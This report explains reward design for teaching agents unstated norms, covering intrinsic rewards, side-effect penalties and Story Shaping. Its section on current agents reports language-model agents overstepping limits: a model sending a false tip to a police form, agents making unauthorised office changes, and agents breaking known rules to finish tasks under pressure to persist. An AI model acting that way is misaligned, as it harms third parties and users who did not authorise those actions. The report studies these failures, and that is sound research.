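# Using Intrinsic Rewards and Reward Shaping to Teach Agents Unstated Norms, and Why Reward Alone Struggles to Express Side Constraints

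## Background on rewards, norms and side constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and shifts towards the behaviour that collects the most reward. Researchers have trained game players, robots and language models this way. The agent learns what to aim for only from the reward, but people who write a reward usually describe just the job they want done. They leave out the many ordinary rules they would expect anyone doing the job to follow without being told. A designer can try to fix this by adding rewards or penalties for conduct, or by stating some rules separately, as limits on what the agent may do at all.

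### States, actions and return

The usual mathematical model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the world moves to a new state and yields a reward. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, so the agent doesn't need to remember how it got there.

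A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses. In general it gives a probability to each action in each state. The return is the total reward the agent collects over an episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a sum in which later rewards may count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward matters, and at 1 the return is the plain sum of rewards. A policy is optimal if its expected return from every state is at least as high as that of any other policy. More than one policy can be optimal.

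Suppose a robot must carry a parcel from a garden gate to a front door. It earns a reward of 10 for delivering the parcel and loses 1 for every step, which discourages dawdling. It can reach the door in 4 steps by crossing a flower bed or in 7 by keeping to a path. Rewards are not discounted.

| Route | Steps | Delivery reward | Step costs | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the flower bed | 4 | 10 | −4 | 6 |
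| Along the path | 7 | 10 | −7 | 3 |

Nobody mentioned the flowers, and the best policy tramples them.

Q-learning, one of the oldest reinforcement learning methods, estimates the return the agent can expect from each action in each state if it acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate a little towards the reward just received plus the best estimate available from the next state. With enough practice the estimates settle, starting at the door and working backwards. The final step brings a reward of 10 and a penalty of 1, so its value is 9. The step before it brings a penalty of 1 and leads to a position worth 9, so its value is 8. The values from the door back to the gate are 9, 8, 7, 6 on the short route and 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 on the path. At the gate the robot compares 6 with 3 and takes the short route through the flowers.

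The algorithm is working correctly here. Each step earns a reward of -1 whether it lands on paving or on tulips, so information about the flowers makes no difference to the return, even if the robot has a good camera and an exact map of the bed, and the flowers are part of the state. More training doesn't help either, because a perfectly trained robot will never spare the flowers, while an untrained one wandering at random sometimes will.

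### The reward as the only statement of what is wanted

Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the environment fixes the states, the actions and the way one state leads to another in a Markov decision process, while the designer has to craft the reward. Often the designer starts with only a description of the goal and has to turn it into numbers. The same framework covers language models, where the state is the text so far and an action adds the next piece of it.

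This practice assumes the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* examines this hypothesis through the example of a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob. Even if the hypothesis is true and some reward could express what the owner of the flower bed wants, the robot learns from the particular reward somebody wrote, which may leave part of that out.

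Textbook advice widens the gap by telling designers to reward the outcome and leave the means to the agent. For example, designers should reward a chess program for winning, not for capturing pieces, because otherwise it might learn to capture pieces and lose. This is sound advice for chess, which is unusual in that the rules already rule out illegal moves and nobody minds how ugly a legal win is. A garden has no such built-in rules, so the robot is free to take any route that is physically possible.

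Designers have long departed from the advice. Yu and colleagues give the example of a standard simulated walker, whose hand-written reward combines terms for staying upright and moving forward with a penalty for motor effort. The penalty concerns how the agent walks. Adding a term for conduct to a term for the task is therefore not unusual, but finding a source for that term is harder when the conduct is a social rule that no motor sensor measures.

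### Norms and side constraints

*The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, permitted, obligatory or forbidden for its members in various situations. Some are laws, such as which side of the road to drive on. Others, such as how close to stand to a person while talking, guide people without being written down. Groups maintain their norms through sanctions, which range from a disapproving look to gossip, exclusion and occasionally violence. A robot in a simulator faces no such sanctions.

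In this report, an unstated norm is a rule of acceptable conduct that people expect an agent to follow although nobody wrote it into the task. The rule may be written down elsewhere. A town by-law might forbid walking on flower beds, for example, but the norm would still be unstated for a robot whose reward covers only parcels and steps. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) distinguishes explicit norms, which people put into words as rules, from implicit norms, which nobody can state precisely as a single standard even though people agree about which behaviour follows or breaks them. A designer can translate an explicit norm into a penalty by hand, at least roughly, but for an implicit norm the designer needs examples of good conduct or a judge who can rule on cases.

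Some norms are side constraints, which limit the actions an agent may take in pursuing its goal rather than adding another goal to be weighed. The philosopher Robert Nozick used the term for rights, as Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* explains. Sparing the flower bed could be either a goal or a side constraint. If it is a goal, the agent weighs the flowers against the extra steps, and a long enough detour would justify walking across. If it is a side constraint, the agent may not take the short route, even though that route has a return of 6. People seem to hold norms of both sorts. Most would forgive an ambulance crew for flattening some tulips, but hardly anyone would let a courier knock over a pedestrian to save a minute. An ordinary reward function has no separate place for side constraints, unlike a constrained Markov decision process, which keeps certain costs apart from the reward.

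### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

Many of the added rewards for conduct are called intrinsic rewards. The term came from psychology, and its meaning changed when researchers began using it in reinforcement learning.

*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) defines intrinsic motivation as doing an activity for the satisfaction in the activity itself, and extrinsic motivation as doing it for a separate outcome. The idea grew out of work on animals. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes how the psychologist Harry Harlow argued in 1950 for a drive to manipulate things, because rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles with no prospect of a reward. Under some conditions, hungry rats would explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating. To measure intrinsic motivation in people, psychologists often tell a participant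 that the work on a puzzle is over, leave them alone with the puzzle and a few distractions, and record how long they keep working on it.

In reinforcement learning, an intrinsic reward is one that the agent or its training system computes, whereas the environment provides the extrinsic reward, or task reward, for achieving the goal the designer specified. Barto, Singh and Lewis date work on intrinsic rewards to the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced methods for imitating curiosity with reinforcement learning. Curiosity was useful because many tasks rarely give rewards. An agent that gets no reward until it happens to reach the goal may explore for a very long time, and a small reward for exploring gives it something to learn from in the meantime. Yuan divides the common methods into those that reward the agent for reaching states it has seldom visited and those that reward it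 when it wrongly predicts what will happen next.

Either way the agent receives a single sum. In the notation of *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the total reward at each step is

r = rᵉ + η rⁱ

where rᵉ is the extrinsic reward, rⁱ the intrinsic one, and η a scaling factor that the designer can reduce as training goes on.

An intrinsic reward can fail to capture what its designer wanted. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose alarm either rings once, at a time the agent cannot know in advance, or never rings. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. One reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves a display blank. The other keeps the display active, showing partly random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows.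 The first mode is better for learning about the machine, but with a bonus for rarely seen observations, every policy that maximises the total over 64 steps or more chooses the second. Two rewards for surprising observations lead to the same choice at any discount factor below 1. The random display keeps generating reward even though the agent has nothing to learn from it. Some intrinsic rewards do better. If the agent starts with a finite list of possible worlds and gives each a nonzero probability of being the true one, the undiscounted total of information gained about them increases whenever exploration strictly improves.

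So far the intrinsic reward serves the task, since the agent explores in order to do better later. For norms, the important use of intrinsic reward is to encode a preference about conduct. *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that rewards are hard to design when people care how an agent brings about an effect as well as whether it does. Its agent computes an extra reward for actions that make its surroundings resemble the world of an example story. As with a curiosity bonus, the training system works out this extra term itself and adds it to the task reward.

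This change of purpose reverses one piece of engineering advice. An exploration bonus that persists can bias the trained policy away from the best one, so *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* recommends bonuses that fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings. A designer who adds a reward term to protect the flower bed needs that bias, because the best policy under the task reward alone tramples the flowers. Potential-based shaping cannot provide it, since it adds rewards in a way that leaves the best policies unchanged. If the added term faded away at the end of training and the robot kept learning, the robot would drift back to the short route.

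An "intrinsic" reward for an artificial agent does not imply intrinsic motivation in the psychological sense. A robot with an intrinsic reward for keeping off flower beds does not enjoy keeping off them. Even in people, following such a norm may not count as intrinsic motivation. Ryan and Deci describe how a person takes in a rule from outside, at first to avoid punishment, later perhaps to avoid guilt, and later still because the person accepts it as important. They class all of these as extrinsic motivation. Under their scheme, someone who walks round the tulips out of sincere respect for the gardener is still extrinsically motivated. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists whether the motivation behind norms is intrinsic or instrumental among the points on which theories disagree.

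The learning algorithm also treats intrinsic and extrinsic rewards the same way. Singh and colleagues argue that no clear-cut computational feature separates them. All of an animal's reward signals, including those for food, arise inside the animal, so the two kinds cannot be distinguished by where the signal originates. In their view, the rewards differ in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to success, which is a matter of degree.

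### The designer's goal and the agent's reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish the goal a designer uses to judge an agent from the reward the agent learns from. They define the optimal reward as the one with which the agent scores best, on average, by the designer's measure. This reward can differ from the designer's goal because real agents have limited time to learn and limited ability to plan. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, call choosing the optimal reward the optimal reward problem.

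In one of the 2009 experiments, a simulated animal scored a point for every time step on which it was not hungry. Water earned no points, but a thirsty animal could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every reward function that beat the best one based on food alone also penalised thirst. Scores peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04 and were high only in a narrow range around it. When the reward function made quenched thirst too attractive, the animal stayed hydrated but scored few points.

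Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested a simulated bird that could see a worm only when standing on the same square. With the designer's own reward, 1 per worm and 0 otherwise, the bird ate about 0.000009 worms per step, compared with 0.006 if it had moved at random. An extra reward for actions it had not tried recently raised the figure to 0.0745. In a companion experiment where the bird could see the worm, the advantage disappeared once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, far enough to reach any worm on the grid.

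These results make a good case that the reward an agent learns from need not be a copy of what its designer wants. But they depend on the researchers being able to check any candidate reward against the real goal, which they could do by counting the food. The delivery robot's designer has written down a goal of parcels and steps, which also leaves out the flowers. A search for the reward that best serves that goal would only find quicker ways to teach the robot to cross the flower bed.

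## What a task reward leaves out, and general penalties for side effects

The parcel robot's reward gives it no reason to protect the flowers or anything else the reward omits. We can split the state of the world into x, the part that affects the reward, and y, everything else. For the parcel robot, x is its own position and the parcel's, and y includes the flowers. The return depends only on x, so two policies that treat x the same way earn the same return, even if one leaves y alone and the other wrecks it. If the destructive policy gains even 0.001 points more through x, it counts as the better policy.

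Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, made this argument with a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward is only for moving the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. They expected such side effects to be harmful on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a disruption is more likely to make things worse than better.

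A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can add a penalty for breaking it. But the same robot could short out a socket or gouge the wall, and nobody can list every such thing. Amodei and colleagues suggested that the designer wants something closer to "do the task subject to common-sense constraints", or perhaps "do the task but avoid side effects as far as possible". The first is a side constraint and the second is one more goal to weigh against the task, though they presented the two almost as paraphrases.

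### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared the reward function to an employment contract. Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what each party must do in every possible situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because the parties can't foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and some things that matter, such as how carefully somebody worked, are hard to prove in court. A reward designer faces the same obstacles.

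Human contracts work despite their gaps because laws and shared norms supply the missing terms. A removal worker whose contract covers only boxes will still walk around the vase, knowing that customers expect it, that a court would probably read a duty of care into the agreement, and that people would think badly of anyone who smashed a vase to save two steps. The robot gets only the written terms and follows them literally. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that researchers should try to build agents that fill gaps as people do, by working out which terms a community would treat as implied.

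In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed workers who have several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Strong incentives for the measured duties draw effort away from the others, so a flat wage can be better than a bonus. For example, teachers with a bonus for test scores may neglect what the test doesn't cover. By the same reasoning, a larger reward for each parcel gives the robot more reason to neglect the garden.

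The comparison fails because the removal worker has motives that the agent lacks. The worker has a reputation to lose, can be sued, and probably has a conscience, and these matter even if the contract doesn't mention them. A reward-maximising agent has no interests outside its reward. It could predict perfectly which terms a court would imply and still have no reason to keep them, unless its training or design gave it one. Recent tests of language models show both failures to know a norm and failures to act on a known one.

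### How current agents handle unstated limits

An agent built on a language model starts with a large advantage over the parcel robot because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people expect of one another. It can usually explain why one shouldn't trample a flower bed. The studies below measure how often such agents act on that knowledge. They don't trace the failures to any particular training reward, so they are evidence about the size of the gap between knowledge and behavior, not its cause.

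Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by its Claude models on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and used the police tip form to report having seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. These prohibitions were sensible, but they "did not rule out form submissions" and so didn't cover this side effect.

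According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached police, and Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all the cases it had found to be minimal. A handful of incidents don't show how often agents overstep, so researchers have built benchmarks to measure it.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) presents 205 scenarios set on a simulated iPhone. In each, the user makes a simple request but doesn't mention a requirement that the agent could discover by exploring a few apps and settings. In one scenario, the user asks to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can share a podcast, one earbud each. The sound is in stereo and the balance is set far to the right, so to pass, the agent must also switch to mono, centre the balance, and make sure the podcast is still playing, since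 switching to mono pauses it. Other scenarios involve deleting files that have no backup or forwarding an email thread that contains internal comments.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the makers of several open-weight models. An agent passed a scenario only if it met every criterion. GPT-5.2-pro did best at 48.3%, followed by GPT-5 at 44.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 at 39.5% and Gemini 3 Pro at 38.5%. The best open-weight model, a version of DeepSeek V3, passed 27.3%, and the weakest, Gemma 3n E4B, passed 4.9%. GPT-5.1 passed 20.5%, less than half the rate of its predecessor, GPT-5. Extra thinking time added at most 1.5 percentage points. In a review of 156 partly successful attempts, they often found that the agent had acted without first checking the calendar, the connected devices or the existing settings.

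The results, published in February 2026, are better suited to comparing models of that time than to estimating how often a user would run into trouble. They don't show that the best agents mishandle half of all everyday requests, because the benchmark includes only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. This excludes the ones that every model got right. The agents also could not ask the user questions. And the strict pass mark gives no credit for partial success, though GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the criteria in an average scenario.

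*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether an agent does too much, whereas many of these scenarios test whether it does enough. Its benchmark, SABench, has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a goal and a separate list of the changes that the user authorised. A program compares the agent's changes with that list. Any change not on the list is a side effect, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when asked to cancel one, or adding a comment to an internal ticket when asked to answer a customer's email.

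Eleven models attempted every task, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus. They met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2%. Among the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, and an ordinary benchmark would have scored these as successes. How often a model met the goal didn't predict very well how often it caused side effects. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met almost the same share of goals, 87.6% and 88.1%, but DeepSeek caused side effects in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

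Much of this comes from 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when Alice has sent two with that subject. The system prompt included an instruction to ask when a request was ambiguous, and the scoring counted any change made before asking as a violation. Models broke that rule in 38.8% of runs on these tasks. The ambiguous tasks also inflate the 12.8% figure because they have no goal to check, so the scoring treats the goal as met in every run. On the 156 clear tasks, which were routine work with nobody trying to trick the agent, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal still had side effects. The scoring doesn't measure harm, so a stray comment on a ticket counts as much as an email to the wrong company.

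An agent might overstep because it doesn't know where the limit is. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) largely removes that explanation. In its 97 workplace scenarios, the agent can't fully complete its task without breaking a rule, for instance by making a payment that still lacks a second signature. The people who could grant an exception are away, so the only acceptable course is to do part of the work, stop and report. In one version, the user states the rule in the request. In another, the rule appears only in an internal document that the task points to.

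The researchers also varied how hard the agent was pushed to finish. In the "persistence" condition, the instructions told it to see the task through to completion, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. Averaged over 12 open models, the agents broke the rule in these shares of runs:

| Where the rule appeared | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
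| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In nearly all the violations of document rules under persistence, the rule's text had already appeared on the agent's screen. A second model read a sample of 98 of these runs and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. Agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason. They treated the rule as something that finishing the job could outweigh.

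The averages hide large differences between models. Without persistence, six of the models broke document rules in 50% to 66% of runs and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. With persistence, GLM 5.3 did so in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. Some models almost always stopped, so this behaviour isn't inevitable in language-model agents. Lee and colleagues didn't test the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but Anthropic has described a similar pattern in its own. Fortune quotes the company as saying that most of the behaviours in its October report were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

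Stating a rule at the start may not be enough for a long task either. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models eight formatting rules at the start of a simulated debugging session and later checked whether the models still followed them. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included a required incident number every time.

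The title overstates these results. Only four of the 12 models in the study have results for individual rules. Of those four, Gemma 4 31B hardly ever broke any rules, and most of the other prohibitions held up well in all four. Mistral still avoided the word "however" in every trial at turn 25. Qwen 3.5 had trouble with a positive instruction, ending its responses with a required tag in fewer than half of the trials. The difference could also have a simple alternative explanation. A model that has included the incident number 20 times has 20 examples to copy, whereas leaving out a bullet point gives it none. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this from fading attention to the original rules, and did not test any rule with safety consequences. Either way, the practical recommendation to repeat prohibitions during long sessions takes little effort to follow.

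### Penalties that name no norm

If nobody can list all the vases, a designer might penalise change to the agent's surroundings in general, without having to say in advance which changes matter. Amodei and colleagues called such a penalty an impact regulariser. The designer still has to define "change", which is difficult.

The simplest penalty they considered is the distance between the present state and the starting state. An agent with this penalty would resist every change, including changes other people make. The parcel robot would have a reason to stop the gardener from planting anything. They therefore suggested comparing the world with how it would have turned out if the agent had done nothing. This hypothetical world is called the baseline.

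Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, proposed measuring change by what the agent can no longer bring about. Their penalty is

d = (1/N) Σₛ max(0, R(b, s) − R(c, s))

where c is the current state, b is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all N possible states s. R(c, s) measures how easily the agent can get from c to s, from 1 if it is already there down to 0 if it can never get there. The maximum with 0 means that only losses count. The agent then learns from r − βd, where β is the penalty weight.

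Suppose the garden consists of 12 squares of paving and 6 of flower bed, and a state records where the robot is and whether the flowers are intact. There are 12 states with intact flowers, one for each paving square, and 18 with trampled flowers. For simplicity, let R be 1 for any state the robot can eventually reach. At the gate it can reach all 30. Once it steps into the bed, it can never again reach the 12 with intact flowers, so the penalty for that step is 12/30, or 0.4. Walking on the paving incurs no penalty, because the robot can always walk back. Crossing the bed saves 3 points, so the robot keeps to the path if 0.4β is more than 3, which requires a penalty weight β above 7.5. The formula doesn't mention flowers, but it penalizes trampling them because the robot can't put them back.

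Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the agent learns how well it could do on each. It never pursues these goals, but it loses reward for any action that changes its ability to achieve them:

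R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, n is the number of auxiliary goals, and λ is the penalty weight. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to photograph the flowers in bloom, which is worth 5 points. The robot could still earn 5 points if it stands still but 0 if it steps into the bed, so the penalty for the step is 5λ. A λ above 0.6 is enough to make the robot walk round the bed.

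Because it uses absolute values, the method penalizes gains as much as losses. If picking up a house key would let the robot earn 5 points on an auxiliary goal that it couldn't achieve before, doing so adds 5λ to the penalty. The method therefore discourages an agent from acquiring power that it might misuse, as well as from breaking things. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it wouldn't penalize picking up the key.

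Both methods were first tested in grids of a few dozen squares. In 2019, Wainwright and Eckersley introduced SafeLife, a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for building certain patterns or removing others, but a careless move near an unrelated pattern can set off a chain of changes that destroys it. SafeLife measures side effects separately from the points by comparing the final grid with the one that would have resulted without the agent.

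Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife with one auxiliary goal. They trained a network to compress images of the game and used a random function of the compressed image as the auxiliary reward. The agent still completed its tasks and avoided many of the side effects that an agent without the penalty caused, though it performed somewhat worse. A single random goal probably worked this well because wrecking part of the grid changes how well the agent can pursue almost any goal. SafeLife suits the method because all the damage there is physical and visible on the grid.

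### Where general penalties break down

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) traces the remaining problems to three design choices: the baseline, the measure of deviation from it, and the strength of the penalty.

Even a baseline of doing nothing causes trouble. Krakovna and colleagues built a small world in which a conveyor belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing from the start, the vase would have broken. An agent penalised for departing from this baseline rescues the vase, collects its reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase is broken in the baseline. Researchers call this offsetting. Similarly, an agent that cures a patient would have a reason to make the patient ill again.

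Krakovna and colleagues avoided this by restarting the comparison at every step. Their stepwise baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, given everything it has done so far. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. Attainable utility preservation uses the same kind of comparison.

Yet people do want some offsetting. Suppose the parcel robot opens the garden gate, and a dog will escape unless the robot closes it. With a baseline fixed at the start, the robot has a reason to close the gate, because doing so brings the world back towards the baseline. A stepwise baseline instead compares closing the gate with doing nothing now, when the gate is already open and the dog will get out. Relative reachability then doesn't reward closing the gate, and attainable utility preservation may even penalize it,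 since keeping the dog in changes what the robot could achieve. The stepwise baseline therefore stops the robot from undoing its good work but also removes its reason to clean up after itself. To tell the two cases apart, the agent would have to know that people want the vase saved and the dog kept in, and these penalties were supposed to work without that kind of information.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead proposes rewarding the agent for remaining able to do tasks it might receive later. On its own, this reward would encourage the agent to interfere with anyone who might make those tasks harder, such as a person about to eat the last of the food. The method therefore counts only tasks that would also have been possible if the agent had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. This means the method again needs a baseline, and the designer has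 to decide what the default policy should be.

Doing nothing can cause harm. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely just stop. For a driver on a motorway, doing nothing means letting go of the wheel, so a penalty for departing from that baseline would count steering as an impact. They also noted that the amount of change measured depends on how the world is described. A spinning fan is constantly changing if the state includes the position of its blades, but not if it includes only that the fan is on.

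Useful work also changes the world, sometimes irreversibly and on purpose, as in surgery, demolition and baking a cake. A robot that posts a parcel through a letterbox can't get it back, so relative reachability penalizes the delivery as well as the damage to the flowers. If the penalty weight is too high, the agent's best policy is to stay at the gate, and if it is too low, the agent still damages the flowers. The formula doesn't determine the right weight. The 7.5 in the garden example came from comparing the penalty with the 3 points saved, which a designer can do only after identifying the damage.

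Some harms hardly alter anyone's options. Amodei and colleagues gave an example while considering a related idea, penalising the agent for having influence over its surroundings. Empowerment, a standard measure of influence, is how much information an agent's actions can convey to its future states. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the agent can only press it or not. They also noticed that the penalty could give the agent a perverse incentive to smash a vase, since this would remove its power to smash it later.

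Impact penalties also miss many violations of ordinary norms. A courier who reads a customer's letters and reseals them leaves the world almost exactly as it was, and so does someone who jumps a queue. The false homicide tip added one record to a database, and the agent could presumably still reach every state it could have reached before, except those in which the record had never existed. A penalty on change would be about as large for an honest tip. The false tip was wrong to send because it was untrue, and neither reachability nor attainable utility measures truth. A designer could add an auxiliary goal such as "keep the trust of the police", but that effectively states the norm. Impact penalties could plausibly teach an agent not to break things, which covers many unstated norms, but they do little to teach privacy, honesty or fairness.

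### Reading preferences from the state of the world

An impact penalty discourages changes to the present arrangement of the world, regardless of why it is arranged that way. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that this arrangement is evidence of what people want, because they have been acting in their surroundings since long before the robot arrived. If a fragile vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been taking care to walk around it.

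Their method works backwards from a single observation of the world, s₀. It considers many possible human reward functions θ and asks how likely each would have been to produce that state:

P(θ | s₀) ∝ P(θ) Σ P(τ | θ)

The sum runs over every past sequence τ of states and actions that could have ended in s₀. A reward function becomes more plausible if people acting on it would often have left the world as the robot finds it. The robot then adds the inferred reward to the one its designer specified.

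In the garden, suppose that the residents have walked from the gate to the door every day for a year. If they didn't care about the flowers, they would have taken the short route across the flower bed most of the time, and the chance of finding the bed intact might be 1%. If they did care, it might be 95%. A robot that starts with only a 10% probability that they care would update to 0.095/(0.095 + 0.009), or about 91%, after seeing the intact bed, without anyone telling it about their preferences.

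The method can also reveal wishes that an impact penalty would miss. In one of the researchers' small test worlds, a person has been collecting apples in a basket, and the robot infers from the basket that it should help collect more. A penalty on change could only have made the robot leave the apples alone.

The inference depends on people having had a chance to do otherwise. The researchers included a vase that stood out of the person's way, where it would have survived whether the person cared about it or not. Its condition therefore gave no evidence that the person cared about it, and the robot had no reason to avoid breaking it. The same would be true of a flower bed behind the shed. The method also needs a model of how the world works, a model of how people choose their actions, and a list of features that people might care about. In the original experiments, the researchers supplied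 all of these by hand. If the list leaves out flowers, the method will mistake a year of detours around a flower bed for a preference for walking on paving.

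## Intrinsic rewards drawn from stories and human behaviour

An intact flower bed is only indirect evidence of what people want. People reveal more when they describe an ordinary day, or when somebody records what they do. Two methods turn these descriptions and records into an extra reward. Story Shaping rewards an agent for doing what the narrator of an example story does. Ethics shaping rewards or penalizes an agent according to how its choices compare with those of people in the same situation.

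### From a story to a bonus

Peng and colleagues developed Story Shaping for text games, in which the player reads a description of a room and types a short command such as "go east". In one of these games, 9:05, a man wakes up to a ringing phone and has to go to work. He can win by leaving the house straight away, and he earns nothing for showering and eating first. If a designer wants the agent to get ready as a person would, they can write a one-sentence story whose narrator wakes up, eats a Pop-Tart, showers and leaves for work.

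Before training begins, a language model converts the story into a graph, a set of triples that each contain a subject, a relation and an object. The sentence "I drink coffee in the kitchen" becomes (You, DRINK, coffee) and (You, in, kitchen). Using the verb as a relation lets the graph record that the drinking happened, even if nobody has specified its effects.

The agent builds a second graph, of its own world, as it plays. Another language model reads the game's text and answers questions such as "Where am I?" and "What am I carrying?", and the answers become triples. After each action, the training system looks for the new triples in the story graph. If it finds n of them, the agent receives a story bonus of rₛ = nρ, where ρ is the amount paid for one match. A second bonus, rₑ, rewards the agent for adding triples that its graph has never contained before, which encourages it to explore.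 The total reward for the step is

r′ = r + αrₛ + βrₑ

where r is the game's own reward, and α and β are weights that the designer sets.

Suppose the agent is in a kitchen with coffee, and that ρ and α are 1 and β is 0.1. It types "drink coffee". The game gives no reward for this, so r is 0. The agent's graph gains the triple (You, DRINK, coffee), which is also in the story graph, so rₛ is 1. If the agent has never drunk coffee before, rₑ is also 1, and the total is 0 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. The triple (You, in, kitchen) also matches the story, but it earns no bonus now because it entered the graph on an earlier step. A second cup earns no bonus either, since it adds no new triple, so the agent can't keep collecting the bonus by drinking more coffee.

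Peng and colleagues deliberately left the order of events out of the story graph, because people can often do things in more than one order, and where the game requires a particular order, the agent can find it by trial and error. Storytellers also skip steps. Someone who describes waking up and eating breakfast rarely mentions walking to the kitchen.

For the same reason, a story can include things that don't exist in the game. There is no coffee in 9:05, so a story that mentions coffee produces a triple the agent can never match. The agent misses that bonus but can still earn the others. Methods that learn from demonstrations usually tolerate such mismatches less well, because they assume a complete record of the task, made in the same environment or a very similar one.

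This tolerance limits which norms a story can teach. In a shop, customers should pay before they leave with the goods, but a graph without order gives the same bonus to an agent that leaves first and comes back to pay. Prohibitions are even harder to teach. Suppose the parcel robot's designer writes a story whose narrator walks along the path to the front door. The robot gets the bonus for (You, WALK, path) on the first paving stone and can then cut across the flowers. The graph has no triple for staying off the flower bed, because that isn't an event in the story.

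### What the text games showed

Peng and colleagues trained one agent with the story bonus and another without it in each of three games, and ran each trained agent 20 times. In each game, the two agents behaved differently but had the same win rate and average score. In 9:05 and in a game about buying clothes, both won every time with the full game score of 5.00. In a game about getting medicine for a cold, both won 95% of the time and averaged 4.75.

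| Game | Average steps, shaped | Average steps, unshaped | Commonsense score, shaped | Commonsense score, unshaped | Maximum commonsense score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 | 16.30 | 7.25 | 3.90 | 0.40 | 4 |
| Buying clothes | 12.35 | 6.30 | 3.70 | 0.90 | 4 |
| Getting medicine | 19.15 | 14.30 | 6.70 | 0.70 | 8 |

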